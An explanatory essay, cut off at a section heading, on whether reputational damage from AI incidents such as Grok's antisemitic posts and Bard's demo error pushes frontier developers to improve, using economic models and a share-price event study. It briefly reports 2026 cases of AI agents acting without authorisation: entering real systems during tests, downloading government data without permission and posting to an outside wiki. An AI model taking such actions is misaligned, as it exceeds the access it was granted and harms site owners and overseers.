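# Whether reputational damage from AI incidents disciplines frontier developers

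## Why the developer's name stands in for the model's record

Reputation disciplines a company when an incident, or the threat of one, leads it to make lasting improvements in its conduct because it could lose customers, investors or staff. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and better methods are not enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. Reputational damage is one possible incentive, but it is unclear whether the damage is large and lasting enough to change what developers do.

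An incident in July 2025 shows why blame attaches to a developer's name, which can stay the same while the software behind it changes. On 8 July, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (iHeart, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). xAI deleted some of the posts, took the chatbot offline for a time and changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*). The company apologised and blamed a software update that had run for 16 hours and that, it said, was unrelated to the underlying language model. Within days of the posts, it also launched a newer model, Grok 4, under the same company and product names.

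### Incidents and the people they harm

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the official definition of an AI incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard.

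Some failures that badly embarrassed their developers would hardly meet that definition. Where reputation is the issue, the term has to be wider: an AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, or fails publicly in a way that embarrasses its developer. Four cases, or groups of cases, come up again and again:

- Bard, 2023. Google's early rival to ChatGPT made a factual error in a promotional video, which contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, by the account of Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*. Google has since dropped the name Bard in favour of Gemini.
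- Gemini images, 2024. Google paused its image generator's pictures of people after it drew racially diverse Nazis. The Verge's *OpenAI's Model Spec outlines some basic rules for AI* attributes the pictures to a filter setting, and cites them as a case where it is hard to tell a bug from a badly built model.
- Grok, 2025 and 2026. The Hitler posts were one of four incidents that Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, listed two days afterwards, and the chatbot ran into further controversy in 2026.
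- The agent incidents of 2026. An agent is an AI model that takes actions by itself, for instance on websites. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents doing things that nobody had authorised, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

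How much a company suffers for the harm it causes depends on who is harmed. A counterparty is anyone who does business with the company and can change the terms, such as a customer, investor, employee or supplier. A third party is someone the company's product harms who does no business with the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024, one that harmed a counterparty and one that harmed third parties. The Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the student, as a user, could stop using it. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%. Those outlets had no purchase to cancel, so their loss hurts Google only if customers, courts or governments take up their cause.

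### Why a model builds up little record of its own

A product builds a reputation when it stays the same long enough for people to observe it. Cars of a given make and year keep the same design, so evidence of their faults accumulates in accident statistics. But a developer that runs a language model on its own servers can change the model from one day to the next without changing the name users see.

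*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The change may be in the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, or in what surrounds the model: the system prompt, the safety filters, and the software that routes requests between versions. xAI attributed the Grok fault to this surrounding layer. If that is right, there would have been nothing to enter in a register of language models and their failings. However, Musk blamed the underlying model in a post of 12 July, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Outsiders had little means of telling which explanation was correct.

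Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers on what they publish. All nine offer dated or versioned names for their models, but none lets outsiders verify that the model answering a request is the one in the published safety evaluation. Seven also run a public chatbot, and none of those seven discloses which exact version is answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the name deepseek-chat for ten successive releases over nineteen months. One name can also cover different products at the same time. Microsoft's Azure service puts a content filter on GPT-5 that OpenAI's own service does not have.

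These scores measure disclosure, not how much behaviour changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured behaviour by giving language models a startup pitch, varying only the founder's name and university, and asking whether to invest and how much. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Two had been retired, and a third was no longer available through the route Facchini had used. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, but its pattern of bias had shifted. The bonus it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. The evidence for a shift comes from all nine measured effects taken together, because none passes the strictest statistical test on its own.

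In the same experiment, however, models from all five providers favoured elite universities in every one of sixteen runs over thirteen months. A fault like that persists from one model to the next and is shared across companies, so the developer's name is no better a guide to it than the model's name.

Models also have short service lives. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, cites trackers that put the usual life of a model at 6–12 months, down from 18–24. Anthropic retired every model in its Claude 3 series between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI will retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release, and *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts 170 biomedical papers that used it. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) tracks 62 models through 108,000 papers and finds that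 researchers' adoption cycles are getting shorter. Providers control the timing of retirement. Facchini found no contract in which a provider promises a stable model, and in both cases where stated and actual notice periods could be compared, the provider had given three months instead of six.

Some of the models behind the 2026 incidents never had a public name. Forlini reported that an internal OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. One of the Anthropic models that reached real systems was an internal research model. Newspaper readers could connect these incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, but to little else.

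Customers tend to stay with a company after it retires a model. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software projects that had to move off a retired model. Among those whose developers named the replacement, only 8% had gone to a different provider, and another 16% had added a second one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 legal analysis, gives the general reason why reputation attaches to the company. It argues that customers observe the reputation of a firm or an industry more readily than the quality of a single product. Whether a company's name predicts how its next model will behave is a separate question.

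### Five links from an incident to a change in conduct

For damage to a developer's name to discipline the developer, five things have to happen in turn.

1. The incident becomes known. This is less certain than it sounds. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported. Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 of the posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The company itself may be in the dark: of the four cases that OpenAI added to its list in October, all from June, it had learned of three only in August or September. Allmendinger and colleagues, who compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved, found that the companies had reported fewer than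 2% of them.

2. People blame the developer. They may instead blame the user who provoked the model, or AI in general. They may also blame the business that put the model into its own product. Le Jeune and colleagues, reviewing public failures of chatbots, found that damage to reputation was the main harm to the deploying organisation in almost 90% of cases, although they traced 76% of the failures to flaws in the model. Sometimes deployer and developer are the same company, as with Google's search summaries. Where they are not, the parcel firm or car dealership whose name is on the chatbot may take the embarrassment for a fault that it did not build.

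3. Counterparties change what they buy or pay, or governments change what they permit. Disapproval alone costs a company nothing. Kim's figures give some reason for doubt here, because projects that reported a breakdown when their model retired were no likelier to switch provider than the rest (7% either way). A retirement is a nuisance and not a scandal, though, and customers may react differently to a chatbot that praises Hitler.

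4. The loss is large and lasting. A share price that recovers in a few weeks, or users who drift back, give managers little reason to rebuild anything. Size is relative to the company: Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single misleading image in Google Search may be too small, beside Alphabet's revenue, to count as a material risk to investors.

5. Managers respond by preventing such failures. They have other ways to protect a name. They can spend on publicity, or bring out the next model sooner so that people talk about that. They can also say less about what goes wrong, in which case fear for the company's reputation weakens link 1.

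The chain holds only if all five links hold. If, for illustration, each link holds 70% of the time when the earlier links have held, the whole chain holds about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Evidence that one link is strong, such as a steep fall in a share price on the day of the news, therefore does little to show that the whole chain holds.

In the developers' favour, managers who expect the public to punish a failure may test a product harder before anything goes wrong. This kind of discipline is hard to observe, because incidents that never happened don't appear in any database, and studies of what companies did after an incident will miss it.

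### Reaction, repair and lasting change

Arguments about whether a company "learned its lesson" often confuse three outcomes. A reaction is an immediate consequence, such as an apology, a pause in service or a drop in the share price. A repair removes the particular fault behind the incident. A lasting change in practice, the only one of the three that counts as discipline, alters how the company builds, tests, releases or reports on its models, and it still applies when the next model comes out and press coverage has ended.

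In the Grok case, deleting the posts and taking the chatbot offline were reactions, while changing the system prompt was a repair. Within hours, xAI also announced a ban on hate speech before Grok posts on X, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). This too appears to have been a repair. It would become a lasting change if xAI kept such a check in place for later versions and for other kinds of faults. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that a fix deals with one failure of one system, while the same type of risk exists in the company's other systems.

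Of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed, 69% led to no operational change, 19% to a patch and 12% to a complete shutdown of the system. They studied text chatbots whose failures reached the public, and focused on the organisations that deployed them, so the shares may differ for frontier developers. A shutdown is no more proof of reform than a patch, since a company can close one chatbot and build the next in the same way.

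Even a lasting change may owe little to reputation. After a July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced tighter limits on its research models' internet access and more monitoring of their reasoning. It cited both the incident and the capabilities of its forthcoming model, Astra. Engineers whose safeguards have just failed would have reason to strengthen them even without press coverage. Legal costs can also prompt change. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and a settlement that large is a reason to act whatever the public thinks of the company.

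## When a damaged reputation costs a company money

A company may keep its promises even where no court would force it to, because customers who feel cheated can take their business elsewhere. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how strong that threat has to be. Their model has no legal enforcement and its managers care only about money, so a company in the model behaves honestly only because it fears losing future sales.

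### The price of trust

Suppose a company promises a high-quality product, and buyers cannot check the quality until they have paid. The company can deliver what it promised, or it can charge full price for the worst product that buyers would not detect in advance and keep the money it saves. If it delivers the bad product, its buyers tell everyone else, and nobody pays the company the high price again.

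Even such perfect word of mouth isn't enough on its own to keep companies honest. In a fully competitive market, the price falls until it only just covers costs, so an honest company earns no surplus on its future sales and loses nothing when they stop. Buyers foresee that companies will cheat, so they refuse to pay for quality, and nobody supplies it.

The way out is a price above cost. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that customers pay a company for keeping its word. It gives the company a stream of profit that it would lose by cheating. The company keeps its promise if

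G / (1 + r) < H / r

where H is the profit that an honest company earns each year, G is the profit that it earns in the single year in which it cheats, and r is the interest rate. The left side is today's value of receiving G once, a year from now. The right side is today's value of receiving H every year for ever. At an interest rate of 5%, the company stays honest as long as G is less than 21 times H.

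A higher premium also makes cheating more lucrative, but a cheating company collects it only once, while an honest one collects it every year. A high enough premium will therefore nearly always keep a company honest. The exception is a company that can increase its sales more than 20-fold while it cheats, assuming a 5% interest rate. That would be hard for a motor manufacturer but is easier to imagine for a software company, although computing capacity limits how many people an AI developer can serve.

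The premium also attracts rivals. They cannot win customers with a lower price, because buyers would take it as a sign of bad quality. Instead they spend money on things that lose their value if they cheat, such as a logo, a shop sign or advertising. This spending works as collateral, since customers can see what the company would forfeit. Specialised equipment serves the same purpose if the company could not resell it for what it cost. By this reasoning, a frontier developer's data centres are weaker collateral than its brand, because another company could rent them.

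Some features of the AI business favour honesty in this model. Customers pay by the month or by the request, so they can leave soon after a failure. A company that expects its sales to grow also has more to lose than its present profit suggests.

Other features of the business fit the model badly. The model assumes that customers know who made the product, since otherwise the whole industry suffers for one company's cheating, and that a company that cheats cannot start again under a new name. It also breaks down if everyone knows when the company will close. Customers would expect the company to cheat in its last year and would stop paying for quality that year. The year before would then become the last one that mattered, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler point out that this need not happen if the closing date is uncertain. Still, a developer convinced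 that one company will soon win the AI race for good might behave as if the end were near.

### Detection and forgetting

In the basic model, buyers always find out and never forget. Klein and Leffler note that forgetful buyers, or a steady supply of new and ignorant ones, would make cheating more tempting, but they leave both out of the equation. Two more symbols bring in detection and memory. Let p be the chance that customers find out, and let f be the share of the lost customers who return each year. The company now keeps its promise if

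G − H < p × H / (r + f)

The left side is the extra profit from cheating once, and the right side is the loss the company should expect from it. If customers always find out (p = 1) and never return (f = 0), the condition is the same as the original.

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from customers who trust its safety testing, and the interest rate is 10%. Skipping the tests on one model would let the developer reach the market earlier and earn a one-time extra $600 million.

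| Chance that customers find out (p) | Lost customers who return each year (f) | Expected loss | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $1,000 million | Run the tests |
| 50% | 0% | $500 million | Skip the tests |
| 100% | 10% | $500 million | Skip the tests |
| 50% | 50% | $83 million | Skip the tests |

A change in either number can reverse the choice. If lost customers never return, the developer skips the tests once the chance of discovery drops below 60%. If discovery is certain, it skips them when more than about 7% of the lost customers come back each year, which is still a slow rate of return for a consumer market. Giving less weight to future losses has the same effect as customers coming back faster. At an interest rate of 20%, the expected loss in the top row would fall to $500 million.

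The developer has some control over p, because it often holds the only records of what its models did. A company that puts less effort into finding such incidents, or publishes fewer of them, lowers the expected cost of the next one.

### What an incident tells customers

All the companies in Klein and Leffler's model are alike. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, assumes that companies differ, and that customers leave after an incident because they learn from it what kind of company they are dealing with. This matters for AI because customers may learn very little about a developer from some failures.

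In the model, "good" companies can obey a rule cheaply and "bad" ones only at a high cost. A company obeys if the cost is less than the expected fine (the fine times the chance of detection) plus the later profit that it would lose by looking bad. There are three possible outcomes:

- Only the good companies obey. Breaking the rule then identifies a company as bad, and the reputational penalty is at its largest.
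- Every company obeys, because the fine is high or obeying is cheap. Customers cannot tell the companies apart. A company that broke the rule would fall only from an average reputation to a bad one.
- No company obeys, because the fine is low or obeying is expensive. Breaking the rule then tells customers nothing about how one company differs from another. All that a company gives up is the chance to stand out as good.

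A heavier fine can therefore either raise or lower the reputational penalty, depending on which companies comply because of it. It also follows that a fault common to the whole industry should cost each company little. For example, Facchini found a bias towards founders from elite universities in models from all five providers, so a customer who hears about it has no better provider to switch to.

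Iacobucci adds that a reputation might never form if a company could change its relevant traits instantly and at no cost, because customers would have no reason to rely on what they had observed. Companies do lose business after misconduct, which Iacobucci takes as a sign that their traits change slowly. An AI developer can replace a model overnight, but it probably cannot replace its managers, testing methods or appetite for risk as fast. It can develop a reputation based on those traits, provided that outsiders can connect an incident to them.

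### Separating lost trust from other losses

Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor at the University of Washington, surveyed the evidence in a 2012 chapter, *Does Reputation Work to Discipline Corporate Misconduct?* He defines a company's reputation as the present value of the extra cash it will earn because the people and firms it deals with expect it to keep its promises. The reputational penalty for misconduct is the part of that value the company loses as customers buy less or demand lower prices, lenders charge more, and suppliers insist on stricter terms.

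When bad news arrives, a company's share price falls to reflect all the losses investors expect, including fines, damages and repairs as well as lost trust. If the company had published false accounts, the fall also corrects a price that was too high. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) illustrates this correction with a company that owns assets of $100 and that investors value at one and a half times its assets, or $150. If the managers falsely report assets of $110, the company's market value rises to $165. When the truth comes out, it drops by $15 even if nobody sues and every customer stays.

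Suppose, to extend the example with invented figures, that the company's value drops by $50 instead of $15, and that investors expect fines and lawsuits to cost $5. Inflation accounts for $15 of the fall and legal costs for $5, which leaves a reputational penalty of $30. Counting the whole $50 as reputational damage would overstate that damage by two thirds. The $100 billion that Alphabet lost around the time of the Bard error may also overstate the damage to its reputation, because investors may have changed their minds about how well Google's product would compete.

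Studies of real companies calculate the reputational penalty the same way. Researchers estimate the other losses, subtract them from the fall in market value, and attribute the remainder to lost trust. If they underestimate the legal costs or the inflation, they overestimate the reputational penalty by the same amount.

### Who suffers the harm

For false accounts, the remainder is very large. Karpoff and colleagues collected all 585 enforcement actions that US authorities began against companies for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Fines and lawsuit settlements averaged only about $23.5 million per company. The 384 companies with enough data lost far more in the stock market, an average of 38% of their value. That figure adds up the share-price movements on every day when news of a case came out, after removing the movement of the wider market.

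The researchers divided the total loss of $152.5 billion into inflation (24.5%), legal penalties (8.8%) and lost reputation (66.6%). For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 was lost reputation. These are shares of total dollars, so the largest companies count for most. The average company lost $397 million, but the median company lost only $21 million. The sample also excludes companies that escaped detection. The researchers very roughly estimate the chance of detection at 40% to 80%, which is high enough for a large penalty to deter misconduct.

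False accounts deceive investors, who are counterparties. The results are quite different when the harm falls on people who do no business with the company. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties. It concluded that law and regulation discipline polluters, and that reputation does little.

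*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of that paper by the asset manager Mirova, reports on 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. First reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69% on average. In the cases with data on penalties, though, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value and the share loss only 0.62%, which leaves no loss to attribute to reputation. When the researchers excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, but this share was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mirova notes that earlier work on fraud had attributed more than 90% of the penalty to lost reputation.

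Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, replicated the original finding on pollution. They then applied the same method to more recent violations and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell by less than they had after the earlier violations. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies that paid them.

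Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides the victim, which weakens the comparison between them. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) makes a closer comparison, within one country and mostly under one regulator. Between 2001 and 2011, UK financial authorities normally announced a case only once, at the end, together with the exact fine and compensation. Investors therefore learned of the misconduct and its legal cost on the same day, and had little reason to expect private lawsuits afterwards. Of the 341 cases, 83 involved listed companies. The researchers dropped those where news had leaked, the compensation was uncertain or something else might have moved the share price, which left 40.

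| Who suffered | Cases | Change in share value over three days | Fines and compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | 2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | None (a gain of 0.43%, not significant) |
| All | 40 | −1.68% | 0.27% | 1.41% |

The wrongs against customers and investors included selling people unsuitable mortgage products and telling shareholders important news too late. Those against third parties included weak checks on money laundering and trades meant to move a market price. Fines alone were higher for harm to third parties (0.19% of company value against 0.13%), so the size of the fine cannot explain why investors reacted only to the first group. Armour and colleagues also looked for signs that the companies were just losing the profit from a practice they now had to stop, and found none.

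Their best-known result is that reputational losses are nearly nine times the size of fines, or about five times fines and compensation combined. The study is small, and 14 cases are too few to rule out a modest penalty for harm to third parties. The gap between the groups also narrows from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 once the researchers account for company size, industry and the 2007 financial crisis, but it remains statistically significant. They also note that, in a study of a much broader set of corporate lawsuits, Haslem, Hutton and Smith found smaller reputational losses than earlier work had. The exact multiples are therefore less certain than the difference between the groups, which appears in several kinds of misconduct and on both sides of the Atlantic.

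The theory explains this by customers' self-interest. A bank that sells one customer a bad mortgage product may do the same to the next, so customers may leave to protect themselves, which also punishes the bank. But a bank that fails to stop money laundering may still serve its customers well, so they can disapprove without having a selfish reason to leave.

DuPont, the American chemical company, is an extreme case. It emitted the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades and controlled most of the information about it. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use this history to examine how litigation, regulation and reputation can all fail at once. In a 2017 version of the paper, they concluded from internal documents that polluting was the profitable choice under reasonable odds of detection, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

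Another version of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* says that the many years between the decision to emit the chemical and any fine made the choice even easier. At an interest rate of 10%, a $1 billion penalty that is certain to come in thirty years is equivalent to about $57 million today.

### When harm to outsiders comes back to the company

This pattern may be weaker if people who do business with a company care about its victims. Employees may resign, regulators may turn hostile, and some buyers may refuse to deal with a company whose conduct offends them. Flammer (2013) suggested that shareholders' view of how companies treat the environment may have shifted considerably. If so, studies of the 1980s and 1990s would understate the penalty today. However, the replication by Brady and colleagues found that share-price falls after environmental violations had become smaller, which is evidence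 against a larger penalty for those violations.

*Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection better support. It studied data breaches and 2,700 other events that hurt companies' standing on environmental, social or governance matters. Share prices fell by 1–1.5% around both kinds of event, and after the broader events companies also lost customers at a higher rate. The working-paper version reports that the companies' market values stayed lower relative to their assets for up to five years. These results suggest that counterparties react to more than harm to themselves. However, the broader events mix harm to outsiders with harm to customers and staff, and the fall in share prices includes any fines that investors expected. The study therefore doesn't overturn the finding that harm to third parties alone costs companies little.

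After the broader events, companies gave roughly $1 million to $1.9 million more to charity each year, which does nothing to prevent another incident. Their political committees also gave $100,000 to $250,000 more per election cycle, with the largest increases at companies with large government contracts. After data breaches, companies did fix the actual fault by investing in IT security. They also raised wages, but only if the breach had exposed employees' own records. Akey and colleagues read this as companies focusing on whichever group matters most to them or has the clearest grievance. A third party with no money to withdraw will rarely be that group.

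The legal scholar Roy Shapira raises a different objection in *Reputation Through Litigation*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog. He argues that reputation depends on information from legal proceedings, so studies that subtract legal costs from the total are wrong to treat law and reputation as separate forces. News of a failure seldom shows whether the managers were careless or unlucky. Customers, investors and employees have to guess, so they abandon some sound companies and stay with some badly run ones. A lawsuit or an official investigation can give them better evidence by establishing what the managers knew, when they knew it and whether they could have prevented the failure.

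If Shapira is right, weakening the law would also weaken reputational discipline, so it would be a mistake to rely on the market instead of the courts to punish companies. The public learns little when a regulator lets a company pay a settlement without admitting or denying the allegations. DuPont again fits the argument, because researchers could reconstruct its reasoning only from documents that came out at trial.

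After an AI incident, customers often lack the evidence they need to decide whether to trust the developer again. When xAI and Musk gave conflicting explanations of Grok's praise of Hitler, a customer considering the next version would have wanted to know which explanation was true and whether anyone had tested the update. Unlike the press, a court could have compelled xAI to answer.

### Predictions for AI incidents

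This research predicts that a wrong answer to a paying customer should cost a frontier developer more than a deepfake of a stranger. A law firm that receives an invented court case from a chatbot is harmed directly, and other law firms will see that it could happen to them. These firms can cancel their subscriptions, and the developer then loses years of payments. But a woman who finds a fake nude image of herself online may never have used the model that made it, and the customer who requested it got what he wanted. Unless other customers are disgusted enough to leave, the developer's loss depends on courts and regulators. Users of free chatbots fall in between, since they can leave but have no subscription to cancel.

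Harm to third parties should cost a developer more when customers can see in it a risk to themselves. Most of the known victims of the 2026 agent incidents were outsiders, such as the owners of websites that an agent entered or altered, which alone would suggest a small penalty. But an agent that ignores a restriction on a stranger's website may well ignore one on a customer's own system, because the fault is the same. Most customers would see no such risk to themselves in a deepfake, and weak checks on money laundering reveal little about a bank's mortgages.

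Reputation probably deters rare catastrophes less than any other harm, relative to the damage they cause. Suppose a company worth $200 billion could spend $500 million on a safeguard that would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident costing the public $2 trillion. The expected benefit to the public is $2 billion, four times the price. But the accident can't cost the owners more than the company's $200 billion value, so the safeguard saves them at most $200 million on average. Owners who care only about money wouldn't buy it, even if everyone heard about the accident and never forgave the company.

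Customers could in principle correct this by paying more for a safer developer, as they do in Klein and Leffler's model, but they would have to know which developer is safer. A company that takes a 1-in-1,000 risk will usually have the same clean record as one that takes none, and it will have saved the $500 million. Near misses could reveal the difference before an accident does, but often only the developer knows about them.

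## What share prices show

Investors can revalue a listed company within minutes of an incident, so share prices are the quickest place to look for a reputational penalty. In the best-known AI example, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, after Reuters reported the Bard error. Share prices move every day for many reasons, so it takes some work to find out how much of a fall an incident caused, though commentators often attribute the whole $100 billion to the error.

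### How an event study works

Economists usually estimate the effect of a piece of news with an event study. They estimate what a share would have returned that day without the news, and subtract this from what it actually returned. *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (2015) calls the first quantity the normal return and the difference the abnormal return. The usual method assumes that the share would have kept its past relationship with the market:

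abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

Here R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, so a share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move, and is normally close to zero. Researchers estimate both numbers from an earlier period that the news could not have affected. *The Price of Permission* (2026), for example, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event.

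Because news can leak early or take time to affect share prices, researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, commonly from the day before the news to the day after. This sum is called the cumulative abnormal return.

They then compare the result with the share's ordinary ups and downs. By the usual standard, an abnormal return has to be about twice the typical size to count as significant, meaning that it is unlikely to be due to chance. If a share typically strays from its predicted return by 1.5 percentage points a day, the threshold is 3%. For a company worth $1.35 trillion, as Alphabet was shortly before the Bard error, that is about $40 billion. An incident could therefore cost Alphabet $30 billion in market value without the day's abnormal return being significant.

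### The Bard error of February 2023

Google announced Bard on Monday 6 February 2023, just over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a promotional clip, a user asked Bard what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bove (2023) reported in *A robot's $100 billion error* that one of Bard's answers credited the telescope with the "very first pictures" of any planet beyond the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, and the James Webb telescope did not launch until 2021.

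According to Bove, the clip was already in a blog post that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published on the Monday. Olson (2023), in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, dates the advertisement to a few hours before a Google event in Paris on the Wednesday. If Bove is right, the error was public for two days before it could have cost Alphabet anything.

On the Wednesday, Alphabet's shares closed down 7.7%, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.11%, as Valetkevitch (2023), in *US STOCKS-Wall St ends lower after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares sink*, reported from preliminary data. A stock analysis from the University of Iowa (2023) puts Alphabet's beta at 1.15. With alpha set to zero, the abnormal return was:

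−7.7% − (1.15 × −1.11%) = −7.7% + 1.3% = −6.4%

Removing the market's movement therefore leaves about $83 billion of the $100 billion. The choice of beta makes little difference to the abnormal return, which is −6.6% with a beta of 1.0 and −6.3% with a beta of 1.3. The result is similar with the Nasdaq 100, which has more technology companies in it and fell 1.8% that day. If Alphabet normally moved one for one with that index, its abnormal return was −5.9%.

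A loss this large almost certainly had a cause specific to Alphabet, but the error was not the only Alphabet news that day. At the Paris event, Google gave no details of how or when it would build Bard into its search engine. The day before, Microsoft had announced that a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's functions was already available to the public. The news agency AP (2023) blamed the fall mainly on Microsoft's challenge to Google in search, and mentioned the error only as part of an "uninspiring presentation". In a Reuters story carried by TechCentral, King Lip, chief strategist at a firm that owned shares in both companies, said people were starting to ask whether Microsoft could threaten Google's core business.

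Microsoft's shares were up as much as 3.4% early on the Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Rejoins Apple in $2 Trillion Club as Rally Accelerates* (2023), but had lost those gains by the close, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. stocks get hit as hawkish Fed chorus grows louder* (2023). Several reports, including Olson's, gave a rise of about 3% for that day, which was not the closing figure and made it look as if investors were moving their money from Alphabet to Microsoft. Microsoft's clear gain, of 4.2%, came on the Tuesday, when it presented the new Bing. The company was worth just under $2 trillion, so investors added roughly $80 billion to its value before Reuters had reported any error by Bard.

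Alphabet's shares fell by as much as another 5.1% on the Thursday, taking the two-day loss to about $170 billion, while the S&P 500 lost only 0.9%, according to NBC Bay Area. The telescope error was easy to understand and investors had already had a day to react to it, so the second fall suggests that they were still revising their view of Google's future in search.

The error alone also seems unlikely to have cost Google so much business. Bard was not yet open to the public, so no customer had relied on the false answer, and advertisers had no obvious reason to pay less for Google's search ads. Alphabet's shares fell only 2.8% the day after its earnings missed forecasts, even though that was news of an actual shortfall. The error probably hurt the share price mainly because investors took it as evidence that Google was behind in a race they had just started to take seriously.

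An event study cannot divide the 6.4% among these causes, because they all affected the same share at nearly the same time. The causes may also be connected. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in the Reuters story, said Google had been slow to put AI into search and, in its scramble to catch up, rushed out an announcement with a mistake in it.

What managers learn from the fall depends on its cause. They would learn to test more if investors punished Google for a careless mistake, but to release products sooner, perhaps with less testing, if investors punished it for falling behind Microsoft. Google publicly drew the lesson about testing, although the testing programme it pointed to was one it had planned before the error came out.

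### How long the loss lasted

Alphabet's shares did not recover within days. The table shows how much Alphabet and two market indices had gained since the start of 2023.

| Close of trading | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February (before the fall) | At least 15% | About 8.5% | About 16% |
| 17 February | 6.9% | 6.2% | 12.6% |
| 24 February | 1.0% | 3.4% | 8.9% |

The index figures for 7 February were calculated from the next day's closing figures in Kiplinger's *Stock Market Today* (2023). The later rows come from the University of Maryland's *2023 YTD Percentage Returns of 5 Largest U.S. Stocks* (2023) and its list for the following week. Alphabet's year-to-date return was at least six percentage points above the S&P 500's before the error and more than two points below it two and a half weeks later.

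By early March, however, Microsoft's shares were doing no better than Alphabet's. Bloomberg's *Microsoft and Alphabet Fail to Show at the AI Party* (2023) reported on 3 March that both were up roughly 5% for the year, less than half the gain of the Nasdaq 100. It attributed this to rising interest rates and the slow payback from the companies' AI investments. If investors had moved money from Alphabet to Microsoft because of the search contest, little sign of it remained after a month.

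The University of Iowa's analysis, dated 17 April, gives Alphabet's share price as $108.87, slightly above its $108 close the day before the fall. The S&P 500 was then at about 4,140, within 1% of its level on 7 February, so in about ten weeks Alphabet had also recovered its loss relative to the market.

Later good news may have offset lasting damage, so the recovery does not prove that investors overreacted to begin with. But a manager who looked at the share price in April would have seen no remaining loss from the error.

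### The Gemini images of February 2024

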